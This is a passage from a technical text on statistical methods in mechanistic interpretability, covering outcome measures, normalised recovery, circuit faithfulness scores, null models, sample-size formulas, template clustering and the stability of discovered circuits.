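|---|---|---|
| None | −1.0 | no |
| Patch any one component | +0.5 | yes |
| Ablate any one component | −0.5 | no |
| Ablate all three | +0.5 | yes |

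Patching any one component changes the answer, but ablating any one component does not. Khemais attributes this to redundancy, which fairly describes the answers but not the scores. The components' contributions to the score add up, so the factorial interaction between any two ablations is zero. A patch moves the score three times as far as an ablation because it inserts evidence for "yes", whereas an ablation only removes some of the evidence for "no".

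Khemais observed a similar mismatch in a small transformer trained to look up values in a list. The input shows either the item to look up or a coded version of it, and a marker indicates which. Patching one MLP layer between the two formats changed the answer 85 per cent of the time, and the median patch moved the score slightly past its value on the source input. The model still answered correctly 57 per cent of the time in the format that had received the patch when Khemais ablated the layer by removing directions from its weights.

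Another of these networks showed a strong interaction between two ablations. Ablating one attention head made the network decode items that were already plain, and it gave the corresponding wrong answer 93 per cent of the time. Ablating the MLP in the same layer as well restored accuracy on plain items to 99.7 per cent, but the network then treated coded items as plain 98 per cent of the time. A researcher who ablated only the head would have concluded that the network needs it to read plain items.

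## Measuring an effect and choosing what to compare it with

Khemais's three components looked redundant when measured by the network's answers, but not when measured by its score, where their contributions added up. The choice of outcome measure can change the conclusion of any causal test, and so can the choice of comparison. A fall of 0.3 in the logit difference is hard to interpret without knowing its original size and how much ablating another component reduces it.

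### Logit difference, probability and other measures

Suppose a network chooses between two words, and one component adds 2 to the logit difference in favour of the correct word. The table shows the size of this effect on other measures, for three starting values of the logit difference.

| Logit difference | Change in probability | Change in log probability | Does the answer change? |
|---|---|---|---|
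| −6 to −4 | +1.6 points | +1.98 | No |
| −1 to +1 | +46.2 points | +1.00 | Yes |
| +4 to +6 | +1.6 points | +0.02 | No |

In the last row, the probability of the right word was already close to 1, so it had little room to rise. This saturation hides the component's contribution. In the middle row, the same contribution looks decisive because the right word was about as likely as not. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer the logit difference because each component adds its output to the residual stream, and the logit difference is a nearly linear function of that sum.

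Measuring effects by probability can also hide components that harm performance. Zhang and Nanda restored one head at a time in corrupted indirect object identification (IOI) sentences, where the original name had an average probability of only 0.03. A probability can't go below zero, so no head could lower this average by more than 0.03. They counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average over all heads, which for a harmful head meant −0.027 or lower. Negative name mover 11.10 scored −0.022, so it was not detected using probability, but it was detected using either the logit difference or the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. When the corrupted sentences used three unrelated names, the probability started at 0.0005, and neither negative name mover was detected using probability.

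The choice of measure also affected the results on factual recall. With matched replacements, restoring MLP layers at the subject's last token had 4.33 times as large an effect as restoring them at its middle tokens when measured by probability, but only 1.22 times as large when measured by logit difference. A researcher using probability would have concluded that the processing is much more concentrated at the last token than a researcher using logit difference would have.

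The logit difference has a different weakness, because it can rise either when the right answer's logit increases or when the wrong answer's logit decreases. Suppose the difference is −3 on the corrupted prompt and +3 on the clean one. A patch that breaks the network so that every token is equally likely brings the difference to 0, which looks like recovering half of the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise checking the two answers separately.

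KL divergence counts any change in the network's output distribution as an error, even one that makes the right answer more likely. This makes it useful when a circuit scores too well because it leaves out components that hurt performance. But it also counts changes unrelated to the behaviour, such as a shift from "Mary" to "the".

Accuracy changes only when an intervention pushes the network across a threshold, so it can miss components that each contribute a little, as in Khemais's example. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend continuous measures for finding components, but they consider accuracy well suited to confirming a finished hypothesis, since whether the model answers correctly is often what matters.

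Open-ended behaviour, such as giving malicious advice, has no single right word to measure, so researchers have people or language models rate the text. A yes-or-no rating has the same threshold problem as accuracy, and the result also depends on the rater and on which answers the researcher excludes as incoherent. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, avoid ratings by turning each behaviour into a question with two fixed answers and measuring the logit difference between them. This gives a precise number, but a model that picks the dishonest answer won't necessarily write dishonest text.

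Several measures take little more computing time than one. If they disagree, Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference most.

### Normalised recovery

To compare effects across prompts, researchers often divide the effect of a patch by the gap it could have closed:

$$R = \frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}}{m_{\text{clean}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}}.$$

A value of 0 means the patch did nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the clean value. In the made-up example of head 8.6, the clean prompt gave +3, the corrupted prompt −3 and the patched run −1, so the recovery is 2/6, or 33 per cent.

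$R$ can fall below 0 or exceed 1, and it becomes unstable when the denominator is small. Suppose $m$ is 0.2 on the clean prompt and 0.1 on the corrupted one. A patch that raises $m$ from the corrupted value to 0.4 has a recovery of 300 per cent. The same increase of 0.3 is a recovery of only 5 per cent on a pair of prompts with a gap of 6. Published scores for whole circuits can also be far from 1. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports 0.07 for a circuit in Gemma and 3.48 for one in Pythia-70M, which can't be the share of the behaviour that the circuit explains.

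One remedy is to exclude inputs whose baseline, the denominator, is tiny. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) drops inputs with a baseline below 0.000001, but that limit only prevents division by almost exactly zero. An input with a baseline of 0.01 is still included, and the same change counts 100 times as much on that input as on one with a baseline of 1.

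Another remedy is a bounded score. The one in *Query Circuits* (2025) is equivalent to

$$1 - \min(|1 - R|,\ 1).$$

The score penalises overshooting and undershooting equally, so recoveries of 0.7 and 1.3 both score 0.7. Any recovery below 0 or above 2 scores 0, so one extreme input can no longer dominate the average. But an input with a small denominator may still score 0 even when the circuit's output is almost identical to the model's. Reporting the raw difference as well as the ratio makes such cases visible.

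### Averaging ratios

Researchers also have to decide whether to average before or after dividing. Suppose a circuit and the full model have these logit differences on two inputs:

| Input | Full model | Circuit | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 3.6 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.00 |
| Average | 2.25 | 2.30 | 1.45 |

The mean of the two ratios is 1.45, which suggests that the circuit overshoots the full model by 45 per cent. The ratio of the two means is 2.30/2.25, or 1.02, which suggests that the circuit matches the full model almost perfectly. The ratio of means also averages the two ratios, but it weights each by the full model's logit difference, so the second input gets only a ninth of the weight.

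Both numbers are misleading here. The ratio of means is close to 1 because an undershoot of 0.4 on one input nearly cancels an overshoot of 0.5 on the other. Adding the absolute errors avoids this cancellation and gives 0.9 out of a total of 4.5, so the circuit is off by 20 per cent.

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, argue for the ratio of means. Methods for finding circuits usually average each connection's importance over inputs before selecting the most important connections, so the resulting circuit is meant to explain the model's summed behaviour. The ratio of means is also less sensitive to errors on inputs where the model barely shows the behaviour. Wu and colleagues found that the worst per-input ratios came from such inputs, even though the raw gap between circuit and model tended to be smaller on them.

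### How the IOI circuit scored 87 per cent

The original IOI paper reported that its circuit recovers 87 per cent of GPT-2 small's logit difference. To calculate this, the researchers kept the outputs of the circuit's heads at the token positions where they are supposed to work, and replaced all other head outputs with averages over three-name sentences. They divided the average logit difference of the reduced network by that of the full one. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) changed these choices and measured the score again.

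| Change to the method | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Remove connections outside the circuit instead of whole heads | Much higher |
| Use activations from a single three-name sentence instead of an average | Lower |
| Ignore the token positions that the circuit specifies | Lower |
| Average over more three-name sentences | Higher |
| Test sentences that name the giver first ("John and Mary … John") | Higher than with "Mary and John … John" |
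| Calculate a percentage for each prompt, then average | Much higher |

Some combinations gave scores above 100 per cent or below 0. The published circuit specifies connections and token positions, so removing the unlisted connections at those positions tests the hypothesis most closely. The median score on that test was well over 100 per cent, which means the reduced network preferred the right name more strongly than the full network did.

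Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) later found similar sensitivity to the ablation method in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*. They scored the same 26 heads with a baseline-corrected ratio of means and got 0.96 with mean ablation, 0.91 with optimal ablation and 0.64 with resample ablation.

Miller and colleagues conclude that the ablation method partly defines the task. Replacing ablated activations with averages over three-name sentences means the circuit only has to determine which name comes next, whereas under zero ablation it would also have to supply the information that a name should come next.

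Miller and colleagues demonstrate this on a tiny transformer whose weights come from a known program. At each position, it outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One connection carries only the positions of the characters, which are the same for every input. The connection therefore counts as unnecessary under resampling, which leaves this information intact, but essential under zero ablation, which destroys it. An earlier study had found its circuits by resampling but scored them against an answer key that assumed zero ablation. Its three automatic methods appeared to make mistakes, but all of them recovered the correct circuit perfectly once Miller and colleagues used resampling for the answer key too and applied all three to connections.

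Miller and colleagues also found large differences between individual prompts, with a few scores in the tens of thousands of per cent. They see this as a sign that the circuit does not match the network on many prompts. Wu and colleagues' explanation is that the model's own effect on those prompts is close to zero. This probably accounts for the outliers, but it is less convincing for the wide spread among the middle half of prompts, since GPT-2 small rarely has a logit difference near zero on this task.

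### Averages that describe few inputs

An intervention that raises the logit difference by 2 on 60 per cent of inputs and lowers it by 1 on the rest has an average effect of +0.8, although no single input shows an effect close to +0.8. *An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis*, an informal note by a researcher who had encountered the problem twice, warns that a hypothesis can look true of a whole dataset when it holds for only part of it.

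In the first case, ablating an SAE feature across all IOI sentences suggested that it was important for the task, but its activations showed that it was involved only in sentences that name the giver first. In the second, steering on questions about gun rights raised the average smoothly, but a significant fraction of individual examples moved in the opposite direction.

Braun and colleagues found the same pattern on a larger scale. They steered Llama 2 7B on 36 behaviours, constructing the steering vector in seven ways. All seven methods increased the average logit difference, but the difference fell for about a third of inputs. This share ranged from 3 to 50 per cent across behaviours.

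Failures on rare cases are especially easy to miss. With mean ablation, the IOI circuit chose the same name as the full model on 99.5 per cent of the prompts that the model gets right, but Zhang and colleagues found only 15.2 per cent agreement on the prompts that it gets wrong. GPT-2 small gets fewer than 1 per cent of IOI prompts wrong, so these disagreements barely affect an average, but someone studying why the model makes mistakes would learn little from the circuit.

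A histogram of the effects reveals most of these problems. Calculating the average separately for each template or name order also helps. According to the note, trying one split after another until something explains the variation would look like p-hacking. Researchers can avoid this by choosing the splits in advance or checking a promising one on new inputs.

### Above zero, above random, and large

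A claim that a component "matters" could mean that its effect is greater than zero, that it is greater than the effect of similar components, or that it accounts for much of the behaviour. Suppose a network has an average logit difference of 3.0, and a researcher ablates three heads on several thousand sentences. Ablating any of 100 random heads from the same layers lowers the difference by at most 0.10. (All the numbers are made up.)

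| Head | Fall in logit difference | Standard error | Above zero? | Above random heads? | Share of the behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.005 | Yes | No | 2% |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.005 | Yes | Yes | 7% |
| 3 | 1.80 | 0.020 | Yes | Yes | 60% |

All three effects are highly significant, but only head 3 could be the main part of an explanation. Head 1's effect is no larger than an arbitrary head's. The shares need not add up to 100 per cent, because components can be redundant or belong to the same chain.

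Random groups can match the candidates in more than size and layer. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) also draws them only from features that were eligible for labelling, so they differ from its labelled groups only in whether they fit the concept. A second comparison substitutes the most influential features, to check that the labelled groups don't succeed merely by changing more of the network.

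Zhang and colleagues extended the IOI circuit to explain more of the model's errors. Adding 63 combinations of head and position raised the circuit's agreement with the model on errors from 14.2 to 75.1 per cent on new prompts, and lowered agreement on correct answers by only 0.41 percentage points. But the test allows only two names, so anything that pushes the output towards the wrong name will reproduce some errors. The study therefore needed two controls, and the extension did better than both matched random additions and a simple bias towards the wrong name.

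A large standardised effect can be trivial in absolute terms. A common test statistic divides the average effect by its standard error:

$$z = \frac{\bar e}{s/\sqrt{n}}.$$

Here $\bar e$ is the average effect, $s$ is its standard deviation across inputs and $n$ is the number of inputs. An ablation might lower the logit difference by 0.01 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5. Then $z$ is 0.2 with 100 inputs and 6.3 with 100,000, though the effect in both cases is 0.3 per cent of GPT-2 small's average logit difference on IOI. Since researchers can generate as many sentences as they want from templates, almost any nonzero effect can become statistically significant.

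Dividing by the standard deviation alone, as Cohen's d does, removes the dependence on $n$, but a small effect can still give a large d if it varies little across inputs. For example, an effect of 0.01 with a standard deviation of 0.002 gives a d of 5. Zhang and Nanda's detection rule similarly judges each head's effect relative to those of other heads. When they measured effects by probability, most heads had such small effects that a helpful head could pass by raising the probability by 3.3 percentage points.

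### Null models

Besides random components, researchers can compare a result with a null model, a whole system known to lack the mechanism. They run the same analysis on the null model and check whether they still get a finding. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its name from a 2009 study that put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis of the time found brain regions that predicted the emotions in the photographs, because it did not correct for the thousands of places it had searched.

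The paper proposes a test that works with any method. The researcher calculates a score $T_{\text{obs}}$ for the real network, such as a probe's accuracy or the effect of an ablation. They then create $B$ null networks, for example by giving the same architecture new random weights each time, and repeat the whole analysis on each one to get scores $T^{(1)}$ to $T^{(B)}$. The p-value is

$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T^{(b)} \ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B + 1}.$$

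If 3 of 100 null networks score at least as high as the real one, $\hat p$ is 4/101, or about 0.04. The added 1s count the real network as one of the draws. If the real network were no different from the null networks, it would be equally likely to have any rank, so with $B$ null networks its chance of ranking first would be $1/(B+1)$.

With n null networks, the smallest p-value the test can give is 1/(n + 1), which is 0.048 for 20 networks and 0.0099 for 100. Twenty are just enough for one test at the usual 5 per cent level. A researcher who tests all 144 heads of GPT-2 small and divides the 5 per cent level by 144 would need about 2,900 null networks.

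A test at the 5 per cent level still gives a positive result up to one time in 20 when there is no effect. The paper's claim that no "dead salmon" findings can remain if the null networks have entirely new weights is therefore too strong.

### Probing random networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies the test to three probing tasks, with 100 random networks for each. In the first, a linear probe predicts whether a film review is positive or negative from BERT's average activations. The probe was far better than guessing at every layer. But probes on randomly reinitialised copies of BERT were also better than guessing, and the test could not distinguish the trained network from these copies at any layer. The trained network's advantage tended to grow in the later layers.

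A probe can succeed on a random network because the network still gives each word its own vector. The average over a review therefore retains some information from the text about which words occurred, and the probe can classify reviews by learning that "awful" tends to appear in negative ones.

The second task was to predict each word's part of speech. Trained BERT beat the random networks only in its middle layers, and by a much smaller margin than it beat a baseline that always guesses the most common label. A word's identity reveals much about its part of speech, and random layers preserve that information. The comparison with random networks therefore measures what training adds, and a layer that doesn't beat them may still contain part-of-speech information.

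The third task was to predict a place's latitude and longitude from its name, using Pythia-160M. The null networks for this task kept the trained word embeddings and randomised only the layers above them. The score was $R^2$, the share of the variation in the coordinates that the probe predicts. The embeddings alone gave an $R^2$ of about 0.45, and this fell to about 0.38 by the last random layer. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and by the final layers the difference was about 25 times the standard deviation of the random networks' scores.

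The trained network's advantage over the random networks looks enormous in standard deviations because the random networks scored nearly the same. If their scores had a standard deviation of 0.004, for example, an advantage of 0.1 would be 25 standard deviations. The result is good evidence that the trained layers add some spatial information, but most of what the probe can read was already in the embeddings.

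### What each comparison controls for

Different null models rule out different explanations, so which one to use depends on the claim being tested. The first six in the table come from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*.

| Null model | What a finding must exceed to pass |
|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | Chance agreement with the labels, including overfitting |
| All weights random | What the architecture, the input words and the fitted probe provide |
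| Random layers above trained embeddings | What the trained embeddings provide |
| One block of layers random | What the rest of the trained network provides |
| Activations rotated at random | What any set of axes would show, whether or not they are neurons |
| Partly trained network | What the network had learned by that stage |
| Matched random components | What intervening on any similar component would do |

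Several null models, such as shuffling labels or rotating activations, take very little computation because they require no new training of the network and at most one extra run per input. But a null model can be irrelevant to the claim being tested. Rotation is a good control for a claim about single neurons, but not for one based on an ordinary linear probe. It preserves all distances between activations, so the probe does equally well before and after it.

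A stronger correlation than in a random-weight network shows that training made a difference, but it doesn't show that the network uses the component. If training had produced unit A of the toy network, the unit's correlation with the subject would easily pass this test, even though the unit has no effect on the choice of verb.

Random-weight networks are also a weak control for interventions. They can't perform IOI, so their logit difference is close to zero on both clean and corrupted prompts, which leaves normalised recovery with a denominator near zero. Raw effects avoid this, but nearly any working head in GPT-2 will have a larger raw effect than a head in a network that can't do the task. Matched components from the same trained network are a much stricter comparison.

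Comparison with a random-weight network can't show whether a finding depends on what the network learned from its particular training data, since training on any text might have produced it. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026) studies how well small language models predict recorded brain responses to language. It uses random-weight models to check whether training adds anything beyond the architecture, the tokenizer and the fitted readout. To test whether the training data matters, its main comparison is between models trained on simple stories and models trained on code, with the same training and evaluation procedure for both.

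## How many inputs, templates and repetitions a claim needs

Researchers learn little from even a well-chosen comparison if the experiment is too small to detect a difference. The required size depends on the smallest effect that would matter, how much the effect varies between inputs, and how similar the inputs are.

### The paired sample-size formula

Most causal tests run each prompt twice, with and without the intervention, and record the difference. Let $\delta$ be the smallest average difference worth detecting, and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the difference across prompts. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, derives a sample-size formula for comparing two models on the same questions. It works equally well for comparing one model with and without an intervention:

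$$n = (z_{\alpha/2} + z_\beta)^2\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\delta^2} \approx 7.85\left(\frac{\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2.$$

The factor 7.85 is $(1.96 + 0.84)^2$. The 1.96 comes from testing at the 5 per cent level, and the 0.84 from requiring 80 per cent power, meaning an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of size $\delta$. An effect of 0.2 logits with a standard deviation of 1 therefore needs 7.85 × 25, or about 196 independent prompts. For 95 per cent power, it would need about 325.

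| Smallest effect worth detecting (σ = 1) | Independent prompts needed |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 31 |
| 0.2 | 196 |
| 0.1 | 785 |
| 0.05 | 3,140 |

These numbers would be much higher without pairing. Suppose the logit difference has a standard deviation of 2 across prompts, both with and without the intervention, and the two values are correlated at 0.875. The paired difference then has a standard deviation of 1. If the researcher used different prompts for the two conditions, detecting an effect of 0.2 would take about 1,570 prompts per condition.

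A researcher can estimate $\sigma$ from the discovery set, but shouldn't take $\delta$ from there, because the winner's curse inflates the estimated effects of selected components. Suppose a head lowered the logit difference by 0.4 on the discovery set, but its true effect is 0.2. With $\delta = 0.4$, the formula gives 49 prompts, which is enough for only a 29 per cent chance of detecting the true effect. Setting $\delta$ to the smallest effect that would support the claim is safer.

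A claim that a component has no effect needs a different test, since a nonsignificant result may mean only that the experiment was too small. With 196 prompts and $\sigma = 1$, the 95 per cent confidence interval extends 0.14 either side of the estimate. An estimate of 0.08 would not be significant, but the true effect could be as large as 0.22. In an equivalence test, researchers decide in advance what range of effects counts as negligible, then check whether the data rule out effects outside that range. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses such tests to look for changes in models' behaviour.

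### Repeating the same prompt

Running the same prompt again gives the same logits, so repetition adds no information when the outcome is a logit difference. Generated text varies between runs because the model picks each word at random according to its probabilities. A steering experiment that rates one answer per prompt therefore has noise from both the choice of prompts and the random choice of words.

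In one of Miller's examples, each answer is right or wrong, and the chance of a right answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. The variance between questions is then 1/12, and the average variance between answers to the same question is 1/6. If a researcher rates 100 answers, the standard error is 0.05 with one answer to each of 100 questions, but 0.10 with ten answers to each of ten questions. Adding questions lowers the standard error more than repeating them because it reduces both kinds of noise.

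Repetition still helps when prompts are limited. In another of Miller's examples, which compares two models on 198 questions, collecting ten answers per question instead of one reduces the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 percentage points. Always picking the most likely word would remove the randomness in the answers, but Miller advises against it because it changes the behaviour under study and can increase the variation between questions.

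### Why templates matter

The formula assumes independent prompts, but prompts from one template are not independent. If ablating a head has a large effect on "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", it will probably also have a large effect on the same sentence with Alice, Bob and a book.

Let $\rho$ be the correlation between the effects on two prompts from the same template, and $m$ the number of prompts per template. Then $n$ prompts carry as much information about the average effect as

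$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With 200 prompts from 8 templates, $m$ is 25. If $\rho$ is 0.3, the divisor is 8.2, and the 200 prompts are worth about 24.

| Templates | Prompts per template | Total prompts | Equivalent independent prompts (ρ = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 25 | 200 | 24 |
| 8 | 1,000 | 8,000 | 27 |
| 40 | 5 | 200 | 91 |
| 200 | 1 | 200 | 200 |

Filling in more names barely helps, because with $\rho = 0.3$ the effective sample size from eight templates cannot exceed 8/0.3, or about 27 independent prompts. The original indirect object identification (IOI) study generated 100,000 examples from 15 templates. If $\rho$ were 0.3 there too, those examples would be equivalent to about 50 independent prompts.

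Treating the 200 prompts as independent makes the standard error too small by a factor of about 2.9. If the average effect over all possible templates is zero, the test will then give a significant result about half the time, instead of 5 per cent of the time. A correct analysis of the same data has only about a 17 per cent chance of detecting a true effect of 0.2.

The remedy is a clustered standard error, which adds the products of deviations within each template to the usual formula:

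$$SE_{\text{clustered}} = \sqrt{SE^2 + \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{c}\sum_{i}\sum_{j \ne i}(e_{i,c} - \bar e)(e_{j,c} - \bar e)}.$$

Here $e_{i,c}$ is the effect on prompt $i$ of template $c$, and $\bar e$ is the overall average. Miller applied the correction to test results from Anthropic's models. The standard error grew by a factor of 3.05 on DROP, which asks many questions about each passage of text, and by a factor of 1.88 on MGSM, which translates each mathematics problem into several languages. On RACE-H, another reading test, it grew by a factor of 1.10, so the increase has to be measured for each dataset.

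This formula is unreliable with very few templates. A simple alternative is to average the effect within each template and treat the eight averages as the data. The threshold for significance is then 2.36 standard errors instead of 1.96. Researchers who estimate uncertainty by resampling should resample whole templates. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* similarly resamples whole questions, keeping all the paraphrases of a question together. It also cites a 2026 finding that the standard errors in typical language-model evaluations are 40 to 60 per cent too small.

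The number of templates also limits what a small replication can show. When Kadu and colleagues repeated their interaction test, all eight templates met the criteria. If the templates were a random sample, there would still be a 5 per cent chance of this result when only 69 per cent of all templates meet the criteria. The replication is good evidence that the finding holds for more than one or two templates, but it can't rule out a sizeable minority of exceptions.

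### Matching the variation to the claim

The sample has to vary in whatever the claim generalises over, which can include the network itself as well as the prompts and templates. A network with the same architecture and training data but different random starting weights (a different training seed) may carry out the task differently, and so may a model from another family.

| Claim about a component | What has to vary | What counts as one observation |
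|---|---|---|
| It affects the output on these 50 prompts | Nothing | None needed, since the effect is exact |
| It matters for sentences of this form | Names, places and objects | A prompt |
| It matters for this task in this network | Templates as well | A template |
| Training this way produces such a component | Training seeds as well | A trained network |
| Language models in general have one | Model families as well | A model family |

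More data at one level does not make up for too little at the level above. Suppose the effect of a kind of attention head averages 0.5 logits across training seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.4. A researcher who tests one network on 10,000 sentences can measure the effect in that network very precisely, but has only one observation about the training method. With five networks, a 95 per cent interval around an average of 0.5 runs from about 0 to 1.

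Comparing networks also requires a rule for deciding which components correspond. Head 9.6 is a name mover in GPT-2 small, but head 9.6 in a retrained copy may do something else. The researcher has to repeat the selection procedure in every network, then test the components it picks. This takes a lot of compute for large models, which is a good reason to word many findings as claims about one network.

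### How much a circuit depends on the sample

Circuit discovery produces a set of connections rather than an average effect, so its uncertainty needs a different measure. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Peyrard and Portet (2025) reran EAP-IG, a popular discovery method, on resampled inputs and compared the resulting circuits. EAP-IG estimates the effect of each connection by attribution patching, using gradients averaged over several steps between the corrupted and clean inputs. It then builds a circuit from the connections with the largest estimated effects.

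They measured overlap with the Jaccard index, which is the number of connections that two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either:

$$J = \frac{|E_1 \cap E_2|}{|E_1 \cup E_2|}.$$

Two circuits of 100 connections each that share 72 have a Jaccard similarity of 72/128, or 0.56. This is close to the average that Méloux and colleagues found under bootstrap resampling. Each resampled dataset is drawn at random from the original inputs, with some repeated and others missing. They also tested newly generated datasets and paraphrased prompts. The tasks were IOI, subject-verb agreement and completing a span of years with a later year ("greater-than"), and the models were GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B.

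The subject-verb prompts were not paraphrased, so the published averages cover different tasks. The last two columns of the table show the averages recalculated over the five combinations of model and task that have results for all three kinds of resampling.

| Source of the new inputs | Published overlap | Overlap, same five combinations | Circuit's answer differs from the model's, same five |
|---|---|---|---|
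| Bootstrap | 0.561 | 0.43 | 38% |
| Newly generated datasets | 0.790 | 0.75 | 16% |
| Paraphrases | 0.799 | 0.80 | 15% |

The low bootstrap figure is surprising, because a bootstrap is supposed to imitate collecting new data. The two kinds of resampling probably started from different data, since the study used both an existing IOI dataset and a generator. In Llama-3.2-1B, the IOI circuits from bootstrapped data disagreed with the full model on 66 per cent of inputs, compared with 15 per cent for circuits from new datasets. The average of 0.561 therefore includes circuits that barely worked. But failed circuits can't explain all the instability. On the greater-than task, the same model's circuits were about equally accurate with both kinds of resampling, yet their overlap was 0.42 under the bootstrap and 0.74 with new datasets.

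Méloux and colleagues also measured how much a single connection's effect in GPT-2 small varies between inputs. The standard deviation was about half the mean when they ablated connections exactly, but often larger than the mean when they estimated the effects with gradients.

Even with this much variation, showing that a connection has an effect takes few inputs. By the sample-size formula, a handful is enough if the standard deviation is half the mean. Choosing a circuit is harder because it requires ranking connections, many of which have similar effects. Distinguishing two connections whose effects differ by 10 per cent and vary independently takes about 390 inputs with exact ablation, and about 1,570 with estimates whose standard deviation equals their mean. The strongest connections should therefore be selected in almost every sample, while those near the cut-off will be selected in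 some samples and not in others.

When Méloux and colleagues varied the data and the method's settings together in GPT-2 small, 464 of the 32,491 possible connections appeared in at least one circuit, but only 94 appeared in 30 per cent or more of the circuits. Reporting how often each connection appears is more informative than presenting one circuit as the result.

Under one tentative proposal, a circuit counts as stable if the average overlap is at least 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap resamples. Two circuits of equal size reach this threshold if they share about 89 per cent of their connections. Of the eight combinations of model and task, only GPT-2 small on subject-verb agreement met it under the bootstrap, with the method finding the same circuit every time. The 0.8 threshold is a convention. Overlap also needs to be read alongside accuracy, because a method that ignored the data and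 always returned the same connections would score a perfect 1.

Another approach is to build stability into the search. *Certified Circuits* (2026) does this for image classifiers and proves that each decision to include or exclude a component would stay the same after a limited number of edits to the dataset. The resulting circuits were smaller and more accurate than ordinary ones, including on images unlike those in the dataset. The proof covers only those edits, so the higher accuracy on unfamiliar images is an experimental finding.

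### A scoring method that varies less

Wu and colleagues trace some of the instability to how EAP-IG scores connections. EAP-IG multiplies a connection's total change in activation by the average gradient along the path from the corrupted to the clean input. Their replacement, CEAP, multiplies the gradient at each step of that path by the change in activation during that step, then adds the products.

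The two methods give different results when an activation moves at an uneven speed. In an example from the paper, an activation changes by 5/3 over three steps:

| Step | Change in activation | Gradient | Effect on output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Total | 5/3 | average 2/3 | 2/3 |

CEAP gives the true effect, 2/3. EAP-IG multiplies 5/3 by 2/3 and gets 10/9, because it ignores that most of the movement happened where it had no effect. It would therefore rank this connection above one with a true effect of 1.

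To compare the methods, Wu and colleagues drew four sets of 1,000 inputs from about 10,000 for each task and found a circuit on each set, keeping the templates separate. They did this for four models with about 100 million to 3 billion parameters. The circuits found with CEAP overlapped as much as those found with EAP-IG, or more. They were not consistently more faithful, so CEAP's advantage is that its results depend less on which inputs the researcher draws.

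### Different templates, different circuits

A better scoring method can't remove variation that comes from the network itself. Wu and colleagues also identified a circuit separately for each of 1,000 subject-verb inputs in GPT-2 small. The inputs' templates fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between them.

A circuit found on one template can have the opposite of the intended effect on another. Wu and colleagues took a circuit found on "The senators like to watch television shows and" and applied it to "The teachers the parent". On the second sentence, the full model gave the correct verb form 0.12 more probability than the wrong form, and the circuit found on that sentence gave it 0.07 more. The transferred circuit gave the wrong form 0.22 more probability than the correct one.

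These results can be consistent with the overlap of 0.799 that Méloux and colleagues found under paraphrase, because the two studies measured different things. Méloux and colleagues averaged each connection's score over a dataset before choosing the circuit, while Wu and colleagues chose a circuit for each input. Suppose that in each of two datasets, half the inputs use one set of connections and the other half use a completely different set. Both datasets will produce a circuit containing both sets, so the circuits' overlap will be 1, even though two inputs from different halves share no connections.

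The studies also differ in their tasks and circuit sizes. The paraphrase test left out subject-verb agreement, the task for which Wu and colleagues illustrate the separation in most detail. Their circuits for the two example sentences had over 700 connections each, whereas Méloux and colleagues' search started from 30. Paraphrases may also preserve the sentence structure that distinguishes one template from another. Finding a circuit for each input in the paraphrased data would show how much of the disagreement comes from averaging.

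Circuits from different templates are more distinct in some settings than in others. In small models trained on code, their average overlap was 0.21 to 0.45, depending on the model and task. Each circuit contained about 5 per cent of the network's connections, and two random sets of that size would overlap by only about 0.03.

Wu and colleagues conclude that finding one comprehensive circuit for a task may be impossible, because a task can be expressed in countless templates. This is a reasonable warning about claims that cover a whole task. But a circuit may well generalise beyond the template it came from, since the many subject-verb templates formed only two main groups in GPT-2 small. Researchers can measure how far a circuit generalises by leaving entire templates out of discovery and then testing the circuit on them.

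They regard the large variation in scores between individual inputs as much less serious. Much of it remained when each input had its own circuit, so averaging over different inputs is not the main cause. For one input, the error (the distance of the faithfulness ratio from 1) was 0.27 with a circuit of 31 connections and about 80 with a larger circuit. Adding connections should not make a circuit that much worse, so this result fits their explanation that most of the extreme errors come from near-zero denominators.

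Such outliers also greatly increase the number of inputs an experiment needs. If 99 inputs in 100 have ratios with a standard deviation of 0.2, and the remaining input has a ratio that is 20 too high, the overall standard deviation rises to about 2. The formula then gives a sample size 100 times as large. Analysing raw differences instead of ratios avoids most of this increase.

### Declaring what the average is over

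A confidence interval only has a clear meaning if the researcher has specified the population that it describes. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, asks for two declarations: a distribution of inputs, $\mathcal{D}$, and a distribution of interventions, $\Pi$. The quantity to estimate is then the average score over both,

$$\theta = \mathbb{E}_{(X,I)\sim \mathcal{D}\times\Pi}\,[Y(X,I)],$$

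where $Y$ is any score between 0 and 1, such as a normalised recovery with values outside that range cut off.

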